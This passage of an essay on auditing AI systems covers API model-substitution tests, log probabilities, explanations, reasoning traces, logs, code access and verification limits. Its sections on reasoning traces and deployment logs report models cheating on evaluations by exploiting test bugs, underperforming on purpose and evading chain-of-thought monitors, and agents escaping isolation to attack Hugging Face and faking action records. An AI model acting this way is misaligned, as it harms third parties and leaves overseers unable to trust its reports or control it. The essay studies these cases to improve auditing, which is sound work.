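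In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a pass is wrong. They set up their own endpoints, half of which secretly served a different model from the one advertised. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67 percent of the honest endpoints and missed 18.67 percent of the substitutions. At these error rates, if half the endpoints in a market were dishonest, about one in six of those that passed would be serving the wrong model.

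Zhang and colleagues also examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three services with a fingerprinting method, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. In their controlled trial, the method had a false-alarm rate of 3 percent and a miss rate of 5 percent, so errors alone are unlikely to explain the result. The finding covers only these three services, and a match to another model is strong evidence but not proof.

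A service can pass a fingerprint check and still perform worse than the official API. All three services passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them the model answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent through Google's official API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. To certify a service's performance, an auditor therefore has to test it directly as well as check the model's identity.

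These tests are harder because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They may vary how randomly it picks words, discourage it from repeating itself or add hidden instructions. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference may therefore accuse an honest provider. If she raises her threshold to allow for all legitimate settings, she may miss real substitutions.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem for providers that replace the model on only some requests. The auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model and measures how unlikely each of the API's answers is under that model. A provider's settings tend to make all the answers more or less likely, so she adjusts for that shared shift. An answer from a different model tends to stand out on its own. She counts the answers that are still very unlikely after the adjustment and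 flags the endpoint if there are more than she would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Each audit used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in API charges. On 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. The researchers also simulated providers that answered 10 percent of requests with a substitute, and the method detected at least 69 percent of these in 13 of 16 settings. For comparison, they adjusted older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same legitimate configurations. The adjusted tests detected none in the settings where the researchers compared them.

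In the three remaining settings, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, Qwen3.8-27B. The detection rates were 42, 33 and 0 percent, and the last stayed at zero when the researchers doubled the number of requests. The method works best when the substitute is noticeably different from the claimed model.

If a test detects a particular kind of cheating 99 percent of the time, an endpoint that cheats in that way has a 1 percent chance of passing, so a pass lets the auditor rule out that kind of cheating with an error rate of 1 percent. When the claimed model was Gemma-4-31B-it, *API-TAIL* caught practically every simulated provider that used any of three other models to answer 10 percent of ordinary requests. A pass there is good evidence against those three substitutions at that rate or above. It is weak evidence against the use of a fourth model that resembles Gemma more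 closely, or against substitution in one request in a thousand.

These certificates also expire, since a provider can change its model the next day. Chauvin and colleagues offer a way to detect such changes. They set the model to always choose its most likely next token and look for inputs where two tokens are almost tied, so that repeated queries give different answers. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks such a tie, which the auditor can detect by sending the same input again. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and estimate that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only output text. The method compares an endpoint with its own past outputs, so it needs no reference copy of the model, but it can't catch a provider that served the wrong model from the start.

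A provider might also recognise the test and send only the auditor's requests to the real model. Asking the same question ten times, as Gao and colleagues do, makes the test easier to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to avoid recognisable patterns. It needs only one answer from the API per question, which the auditor ranks among many answers from her own copy of the model. If the API serves the same model, its answers should be equally likely to land at any rank.

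Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, doubt that text-only tests can reliably detect substitution by providers who swap models at random or evade known benchmarks. They suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program is running in them. A customer could then check which model is running without inferring it from the answers, but only if the provider agrees to install the hardware and accepts the loss of performance.

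## What outputs with context add

An API provider can give an auditor more than text without installing special hardware or handing over the weights. It can return the probabilities the model assigned to each word, explain individual decisions, pass on the model's written reasoning, or share its logs and internal documents. Each of these lets the auditor test claims that would be hard or impossible to test from the text alone, but the auditor has to trust whoever supplies the material.

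| Addition | Example of a claim she can test | Whom she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The model behind an API hasn't changed, even slightly | The provider, to return the real values |
| Explanations | A loan tool ignores the applicant's postcode | The company, unless she can check the explanations with queries |
| Reasoning traces | The model solved a task without cheating | The company, to pass on the full text, and the model, to write down what it is doing |
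| Deployment logs | Agents attacked another company for a particular reason | The company, to hand over complete logs, and the system, not to have altered them |
| Documentation | The developer didn't train the model to hide its reasoning | The developer, for nearly everything |

### Probabilities

Some APIs return the answer along with the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. An auditor checking whether the model has changed can compare these numbers directly, whereas with text alone she has to estimate them from many sampled answers.

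*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. The auditor sends the single letter "x" ten times, asks for one token each time, and records the log probabilities. Later she repeats this. The numbers vary slightly even if the model is unchanged, partly because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. She therefore averages the ten values for each token and compares the averages. If "the" moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and "a" from −1.20 to −1.10, the average size of the shift is 0.11. To see whether noise could explain this, she repeatedly splits all 20 sets of readings at random into two groups of ten and recomputes the shift. If only one split in a hundred gives a shift of 0.11 or more, the model has probably changed.

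The researchers compared this test with two that read only text. One is Gao and colleagues' method, which compares sampled answers, and the other tracks how many of 100 algebra questions the model gets right. They tried all three on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some versions differed from the original by a single step of extra training. The detection score below is the probability that a changed model produces a larger test result than an unchanged one, so a test no better than chance scores 0.5. The cost is for one test every hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

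| Test | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The first two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the log-probability test's clearest advantage over the algebra test is its lower price. It is also much better at detecting some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of 0.1 percent of a model's weights, while the algebra test needed a loss of about 6 percent and Gao and colleagues' method needed 50 percent. All three tests struggled with a lightweight form of fine-tuning that barely changes the model.

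The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They couldn't confirm these changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and two other providers didn't reply. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so an auditor can use it to refute the claim that nothing has changed but not to identify what changed.

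The provider could cheat by recognising the letter "x" and returning stored values. The auditor could check the values by sampling, since a token with a stated probability of 0.3 should appear in about 30 percent of answers, but that would require the sampling that the probabilities were supposed to replace. Providers can also refuse to return probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23 percent returned them. Providers have some reason to refuse, because outsiders have used log probabilities to reconstruct prompts and extract part of a proprietary model.

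An auditor who can't see probabilities can largely make up for it by choosing her inputs well. The later method of Chauvin and colleagues reads only text, but it performs about as well as the log-probability test by using inputs where two tokens are almost tied. They prove that when a model always picks its most likely token, a small change in the weights is almost undetectable on an ordinary input but very easy to detect on an exact tie. Finding such inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints they tested. Probabilities therefore mainly save the auditor money, since she could in principle estimate any of them by sampling.

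### Explanations

Some companies attach an explanation to each decision. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyzes when this reduces the number of queries an audit needs. The auditor tests whether a tool is sensitive to a particular feature, for example whether a loan tool ever gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in postcode. Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of such applicants. If more than 1 percent of all such pairs get different decisions, 300 random pairs give her a 95 percent chance of finding such a pair.

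She may need only one query if the tool returns a *counterfactual explanation*, which is the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, the inputs whose weighted total is exactly at the cutoff form a flat surface, and the shortest path to that surface is at right angles to it. Moving along that path changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same must have a weight of zero.

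For example, a tool might give income a weight of 3 and savings a weight of 4, and an applicant might fall 10 points short. If the tool ignores postcodes, the nearest successful applicant has 1.2 more units of income, 1.6 more units of savings and the same postcode. If the tool also scores postcodes, with a weight of 1, the nearest successful applicant has about 1.15 more units of income, 1.54 more units of savings and a postcode score 0.38 higher. The auditor can tell from the change in postcode that the tool uses it.

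Other explanations can be true but useless. An *anchor explanation* describes a range of inputs around the applicant that all get the same decision. Suppose a lender accepts everyone above a cutoff credit score, and the auditor sees it accept someone with 700. She learns nothing new from the explanation that the lender accepts everyone between 700 and 750, but from a range of 650 to 750 she could conclude that the cutoff is no higher than 650. Yadav and colleagues' worst-case bound on the number of queries is about the same with anchors as without them. But in an experiment on income data, with more typical anchors, their auditor needed fewer than half as many queries.

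For a decision tree, which reaches a decision by asking questions about the applicant, the explanation can be the path through the tree. If the path includes a question about the postcode, the auditor can stop. Otherwise, she changes one of the applicant's other features to explore a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries she needs is proportional to the size of the tree, but the average is far lower. On one credit dataset, with a tree of 1,030 nodes, she needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

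However, a path shows which features the tree checks, not whether they affect the decision. A tree can check the postcode and reach the same decision either way, so the auditor might flag a feature that never affects anyone. Yadav and colleagues call a property *testable* if any two models that give the same answer to every input also agree on the property. Whether the postcode ever changes a decision is testable, so explanations can only reduce the number of queries needed. An honest path can also show that the tool checks the postcode, which is not testable and so cannot be established by any number of queries.

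All these results assume that the company tells the truth. If it answers every query from a model other than the one it uses, the auditor can't detect this. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who would answer in the company's place. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can check them, but the checks may take more queries than the explanations save. In the loan example with a postcode weight of 1, the company could claim that the nearest successful applicant has 1.2 more units of income, 1.6 more of savings and the same postcode. The tool would accept this person, but a slightly nearer successful applicant exists. If the auditor tests random applicants who are nearer than the one the company named, the tool will accept only about one in 3,600 and so expose the lie.

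Anchors also take many queries to check. An auditor may need about 18,000 to confirm, within one percentage point, that the stated share of an anchor's range gets the same decision. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who expects lies to ignore anchors and test random pairs.

### Reasoning traces

Language models can also explain their answers in words, but these explanations lack the guarantee that a linear classifier's geometry provides, so they may not match how the model reached its answer. Auditors often value the chain of thought more, because the model writes it while working on the task.

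In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much can depend on seeing more than the final result. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

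- As failures, which is METR's usual rule, they gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes, they gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

An auditor with only the final scores would have counted the cheating as success and reported the highest figure, more than twenty times the one from METR's usual rule. METR could see more than the scores because it ran the tasks in its own test environment and OpenAI gave it the raw chain of thought. METR doesn't report how many cheating attempts it found from the model's actions and how many from its reasoning, so the example doesn't show what the reasoning alone added. The distinction matters because an auditor who runs the tasks herself can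 record the actions but has to trust the developer for the reasoning.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

A test in METR's June progress report (2026) suggests how much reasoning traces might add. A researcher playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to fool such monitors. This argument assumes that a model has to write down its plans.

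That assumption may be weakening. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model's *monitorability*, how well someone can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

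These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But Astra may not always need an instruction to evade a monitor. In one evaluation, simply telling it about a monitor could make it write much shorter reasoning, according to the system card as quoted by Gizmodo. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

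A clean result is weaker evidence when the reasoning reveals only some misbehaviour, just as it is when the system recognises some of the auditor's queries. If the reasoning reveals one case of misbehaviour in ten, 1,000 clean traces are about as strong evidence as 100 would be if it revealed every case. The share of cases revealed may also fall when the model suspects that someone is reading its reasoning.

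METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release cannot settle whether it has, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

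### Deployment logs

Logs can show what a system did when no auditor was watching. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings of two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher who spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices.

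The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Outputs alone would have shown far less. As METR understands it, the scorer for the hacking tasks didn't check how an agent got its answer, so nobody could tell from a score whether the agent had cheated. Hugging Face could see the intrusion from its side, but an outsider who saw agents downloading private datasets could easily have concluded that they were only trying to steal the answers to their tasks.

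The reasoning suggested a different main motive. Many tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

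The investigators had to rely on AI for much of their analysis because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR reports that the model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have described their behaviour too charitably. METR saw no specific case of lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

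The agents had also experimented with faking the record of some actions, so about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out subtler ones. An auditor who reads logs therefore has to ask whether the system could alter them, even if the company is honest.

### Documentation of training and internal tests

Some questions about a system concern its history. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes. The Decoder lists questions such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. These properties are not testable in Yadav and colleagues' sense, because two models could answer every input identically after different training, so an auditor needs records of the training.

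Such records also help her interpret other evidence. METR found it reassuring, for example, that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought. Penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning might teach it to hide them. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the developer did this before she can judge how far to trust a clean reasoning trace, and she can't find out by querying the model.

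An auditor can check some documents against the system. If a developer lists the results of 1,000 internal tests, she can pick 50 at random and repeat them through the API. If all 50 match and the model answers consistently, she can be 95 percent confident that at most about 6 percent of the listed results are wrong. But this check doesn't reveal results that the developer left out. If an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing a safety test by luck, a developer who runs 20 independent versions of the test will probably get at least one pass and could report only that one.

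Access to internal information can also give the developer some control over what the auditor publishes. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared internal incidents and answered a questionnaire, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR states that this didn't change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

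### Who chooses the records

Suppose a company stores a million chatbot conversations, and the chatbot helps with a dangerous request in 1 percent of them. If the company chooses which 300 conversations the auditor sees, it can choose only harmless ones. A company with no harmful conversations could provide the same evidence, so the auditor's advantage in telling the two companies apart is zero, however detailed the logs are. If she instead draws 300 at random from the complete archive, she has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one harmful conversation, and her advantage is 0.95.

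METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident started with records that OpenAI had selected. The first set, about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had exchanged. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message in the set for only three of them. With so few messages, the true share of attack messages whose writers were in the set could be between about 4 and 48 percent, which still meant that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the activity.

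OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators traced another random sample of messages and concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity there. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so METR estimates that they captured only a bit over 90 percent of that activity. The check required two sets of records, and both came from OpenAI, so it would not reveal an exchange that was missing from both. METR also found signs that agents had communicated elsewhere, but believes this was a small minority of the activity.

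An auditor who can't query the system has only what the theory of outcome indistinguishability calls *sample access*, even if she has a complete archive. Explanations, reasoning or logs in each file give her more information about the archived cases, but she still can't ask about other cases. An auditor who receives probabilities or reasoning in reply to her own queries has *oracle access* with more informative answers.

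The theorem about the gap between these levels assumes that a file contains only the record, the outcome and the forecast. A richer file could also include the answers the auditor would have asked for, such as the program's forecasts for the smaller networks in the clique-counting proof. She could then check the outcome without any queries, as long as those answers came from the program. But a developer who prepares the files could insert answers that hide the program's errors, and without queries the auditor could not compare them with what the program does.

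METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol when it evaluated it, but it couldn't query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreed scope of the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts alone could not have answered that question, because they record only the circumstances the agents met.

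## What weights and code add in principle, and where the gain stops

An auditor with a system's complete code and enough computing power can answer all her own queries by running the code, so code access is at least as strong as oracle access. Dwork and colleagues work out how large her tests must be for this argument to hold. We can describe a circuit of a billion logic gates, for example, by listing each gate's type and the addresses of its two inputs. This takes about 64 bits per gate, or eight gigabytes in total. To run any circuit from such a list, the auditor needs a general-purpose simulator somewhat larger than the circuit. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the size of the tests grow with the length of the code, whereas at the three lower levels of access it can stay fixed.

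When an auditor has her own copy of the model, the provider also can't see her questions in its logs, answer them with a different model or limit how many she asks. She still has to check that the company serves the same model to the public, but she can use her copy as the reference that tests such as Gao and colleagues' require. A model that recognises tests from the questions alone can still do so on her machine.

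### A key left in the code

The simulation argument doesn't show that code access is ever strictly stronger than oracle access, and Dwork and colleagues give no example where it is. We can construct one with a standard cryptographic tool called a *pseudorandom function*, which uses a secret key, say 128 random bits, to turn each record into a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute this bit quickly. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the bit from a coin toss, even after seeing the function's outputs for many other records. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist but haven't proved it.

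Suppose such a function determines which patients survive. The hospital's program predicts a 0.5 probability of survival for every patient, but its code also contains the function's key, in a line that never runs.

An auditor with query access learns nothing from her queries, because she already knows every answer will be 0.5. To find a flaw, she would have to distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses without the key, so her advantage is practically zero. An auditor with the code can read the key, compute each patient's real outcome and output 1 if the outcome in the file matches. She outputs 1 on all the real files and about half of the simulated ones, so her advantage is about 1/2.

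The example works only if someone draws the key at random after the auditor has fixed her tests. For any particular key, there is a small test with that key built in, and a class that contains all small tests would include it. Dwork and colleagues use the same trick to replace a lunchtime auditor's note. An auditor who commits to her tests first can only guess the key. Even with a trillion tests, each containing a different guess, the chance that one is right is about 3 in 10^27. Fixing the tests first is realistic, since auditors usually choose their methods before they see the system.

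We must also rule out a test that outputs 1 too often for some keys and too rarely for others, so that its errors average out. Suppose we run the test on two files made with the same key. If its rate of outputting 1 varied a lot from key to key, it would output 1 on both files more often than if the outcomes were coin tosses. We could then use the pair of files to tell the function from coin tosses, which we assumed is impossible.

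How much the auditor gains from the code depends entirely on what the developer left in it. If the developer deletes the unused line, every forecast stays the same, still wrong by fifty percentage points, but no efficient test can expose the program, even one that reads the code. The closest practical parallel is a model that underperforms on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities. Its weights contain information that its answers don't reveal, although extracting it from a large network is much harder than reading a line of text.

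### Programs whose code always reveals something

The developer in this example could remove the leak, but no tool can rewrite every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved this in 2001 in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, where they called a tool that rewrites programs this way a *virtual black-box obfuscator*. According to the summary in *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020), anything that someone can learn from the rewritten program must also be learnable by someone who can only query the original.

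Their proof centers on two programs. The first, the vault, returns a secret message if given the right 128-bit password and returns 0 otherwise. The second, the checker, takes a program as input, runs it on the password, and outputs 1 if the secret message comes back.

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether the vault is real or an empty program that always returns 0. If she has the code of both programs, she can give the vault's code to the checker, which outputs 1 if the vault is real and 0 if it is empty, so her advantage is 1. If she can only send queries, she can try passwords on the vault and send her own programs to the checker, but she can't send it the vault's code, because she doesn't have it. She has to guess the password or the message, so her advantage is practically zero.

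Rewriting the two programs doesn't help the developer. The new versions must give the same answers, so the auditor can still run the new checker on the new vault. The result also holds for a single program, because we can combine the two with a switch. The full proof is more complicated because a checker with fixed-length inputs may be too small to accept the vault's code. Barak and colleagues solve this by letting the auditor submit the vault gate by gate, in encrypted form.

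*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion for pseudorandom functions, which are far more common in cryptography than the vault and its checker. The paper assumes that weaker obfuscators exist, which hide only which of two equivalent programs of the same size the code came from. Virtual black-box obfuscation is then impossible for every family of pseudorandom functions if the person reading the code may also have additional information. That information can depend on the family alone and reveal nothing about the particular key. Code can therefore reveal more to a reader who has other information to combine with it.

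These results show that an auditor can sometimes learn more from a program's code than from its answers. They don't show that the code of a given hiring tool or chatbot reveals anything useful, because the programs in the proofs are designed to leak information. The 2020 paper also notes that cryptographers have built working obfuscators for narrower classes of programs, so under cryptographic assumptions there is some hidden behaviour that no efficient inspector of the weights can find.

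### Functions that queries already reveal

Code adds much less if the auditor can reconstruct the function from its outputs. Suppose a risk score is a weighted sum of 20 features plus a constant. The auditor can find the constant by querying a record with every feature set to 0, then find the weights by querying 20 records, each with a different feature set to 1 and the rest set to 0. After these 21 queries, she can write a program that produces the same scores, and she can learn anything about the scores from it that she could learn from the company's code.

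The auditor assumed that the score is a weighted sum, which she can confirm by reading the code but not by making queries. If the program is short and readable, she would also see the lender's secret rule against credit scores of exactly 612, which her ten queries would probably miss. For a simple tool, then, code access mainly lets the auditor learn the type of model instead of assuming it, after which a few queries can determine the rest.

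Yan and Zhang showed that knowing the type of model saves hardly any queries when the family of models is very rich. The same may be true of large neural networks, so the auditor has to learn something from the particular weights.

### Why nobody can check every claim

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

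For example, no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "reject". If such a tool existed, we could use it to find out whether an arbitrary program P ever stops running. We would write a new program that ignores its input, runs P without displaying any output, and then prints "reject". The new program would print "reject" exactly when P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether every program stops. A real tool can still give correct answers about many programs if it sometimes answers "don't know" or fails to finish.

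A neural network that computes one answer from an input of limited length always stops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. In principle, an auditor could try every input, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An AI agent that can keep working indefinitely, with tools and external storage, is more like the general programs the theorem covers.

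With the weights, the auditor can look for a shortcut, but no shortcut is likely to work for every network. We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose each applicant's record contains yes-or-no entries, written as 1 or 0, and one condition in the puzzle is "a or b or not c". This condition fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A *ReLU*, a common network unit, computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with 0. The ReLU max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network that adds up one such unit per condition outputs the number of conditions a record violates.

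To verify that the output is always at least 1, an auditor has to show that no record meets all the conditions. This is the satisfiability problem, and every known method for it takes exponential time on some cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying claims about ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore give fast methods for satisfiability and thousands of other problems believed to be hard. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

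Katz and colleagues also built a solver. Each ReLU either outputs 0 or passes on its sum unchanged. If we fix which units do which, the whole network becomes linear, and standard methods can check it quickly. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, such patterns. The solver delays deciding what each unit does for as long as possible, and many of these decisions turn out to be unnecessary. Katz and colleagues used it on networks with 300 units and only five inputs, designed to advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved claims such as a limit on one of the network's scores whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

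Later tools can handle image classifiers with far more units, but they usually prove narrower claims. A typical proof shows that the label of one particular photograph stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount, and it does not cover other photographs.

### Proofs computed from the weights

Even when an auditor cannot find an exact answer, they can use the weights to compute a limit on the output that holds for every input. Suppose a network takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and outputs the sum of two units, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). Neither unit can exceed 1, so the auditor can prove, without running the network, that the output never exceeds 2.

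But the limit is loose. Only one of the two units can be positive at a time, so the output never exceeds 1. If the rule requires an output below 1.5, the network complies, but the auditor can't prove it from this limit. She can prove it by treating x ≥ y and x < y separately, since one of the units is 0 in each case. With n units, there may be as many as 2^n cases. Practical verifiers combine quickly computed limits with splitting into as many cases as time allows.

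An auditor with the weights may also be able to verify the smoothness assumption, which an auditor with only queries has to take on trust. For the loan tool with two inputs, this was the assumption that the score never changes by more than the larger of the two inputs' changes. If the tool has one layer of ReLUs, the assumption is true whenever the absolute values of the weights into each ReLU add up to at most 1 and the absolute values of the weights from the ReLUs to the score also add up to at most 1. The auditor can compute these sums from the weights.

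In deep networks, the same calculation soon becomes useless. If the weights into each unit add up to 2, every layer could double the size of a change. After ten layers, the calculation guarantees only that the score changes by at most 1,024 times as much as the inputs, which doesn't help if the score has to stay between 0 and 1. The true changes may be far smaller, but the auditor hasn't proved it.

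In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to get better limits by understanding how a model works. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each. The simplest proof is to run the model on every list, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each additional number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the weights, for example that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

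They compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate account of the mechanism led to tighter bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure add up. Suppose the model gives the right answer a lead of 1 over the next candidate, but 32 small unexplained effects each shift that lead by up to 0.1. If their directions are random, the total shift will typically be at most about 0.6, so the model will be right. But a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all point the same way, which gives a shift of 3.2. The proof therefore fails even though the model almost always gives the right answer.

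An auditor who only wants the average accuracy on random lists would do better to sample. If the model gets 3,000 random lists right, the 3/n bound limits its error rate to 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, however complicated the model is. A proof has no chance of error and doesn't depend on a random sample, but Gross and colleagues could obtain one only for tiny models with a simple task. A proof also requires a precise claim, such as "the output is the largest number in the list," and nobody has a comparably precise definition of a harmful answer.

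### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center aim for something weaker than a proof. They try to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular output on inputs from a known distribution, even if the output is too rare to turn up in a sample.

They tested several methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. For each kind and each model, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each token was its top choice for the next token. They selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities in at most 65,536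 runs.

With that budget, random sampling has about a 0.7 percent chance of finding a one-in-ten-million output. If it finds none, the 3/n bound gives an upper limit about 460 times the true probability. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion output would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

One approach is *importance sampling*, in which the auditor draws inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million triggers the output, and she finds a distribution in which each of these triggers is 10,000 times more common. In 1,000 draws, she expects about ten triggers. She counts each one as 1/10,000 of a trigger, so if she sees ten, her estimate is 10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

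Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find such distributions. Their first method raises the probability of individual tokens that tend to make the output more likely. Their second takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that work only together. This second method adapts a known technique for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Wu and Hilton note that other methods of searching for failures can provide estimates in the same way if the auditor can calculate how likely each input is under both distributions.

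If the search finds no triggers, the estimate is zero, even though the output may be possible. Importance sampling is, in principle, unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. Because they are also never negative, they can be 20 or more times the true value at most 5 percent of the time. An auditor who gets an estimate of two in ten million can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true probability is above one in 100 million. This gives her no upper limit, because the average may depend on rare runs that find a large group of triggers. Importance sampling can thus refute a claim that an output is extremely rare, but a low estimate doesn't prove the claim.

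Wu and Hilton's other approach runs the model on random inputs instead of searching for triggers. It records the model's activations just before the model chooses a token and estimates how often more extreme activations would occur. The better of their two methods of this kind, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method can count, without checking each one, how many would produce the output.

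Suppose the output requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each occurring once in 10,000 inputs. The auditor would expect to record each about six or seven times. If the parts are independent, they occur together once in 100 million inputs, so the auditor would expect to record no input with both, and recombining the recorded parts gives roughly that probability. But if the two unusual parts always occur together, the true probability is one in 10,000, and the estimate is 10,000 times too low. Wu and Hilton choose the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other in the rare cases that matter.

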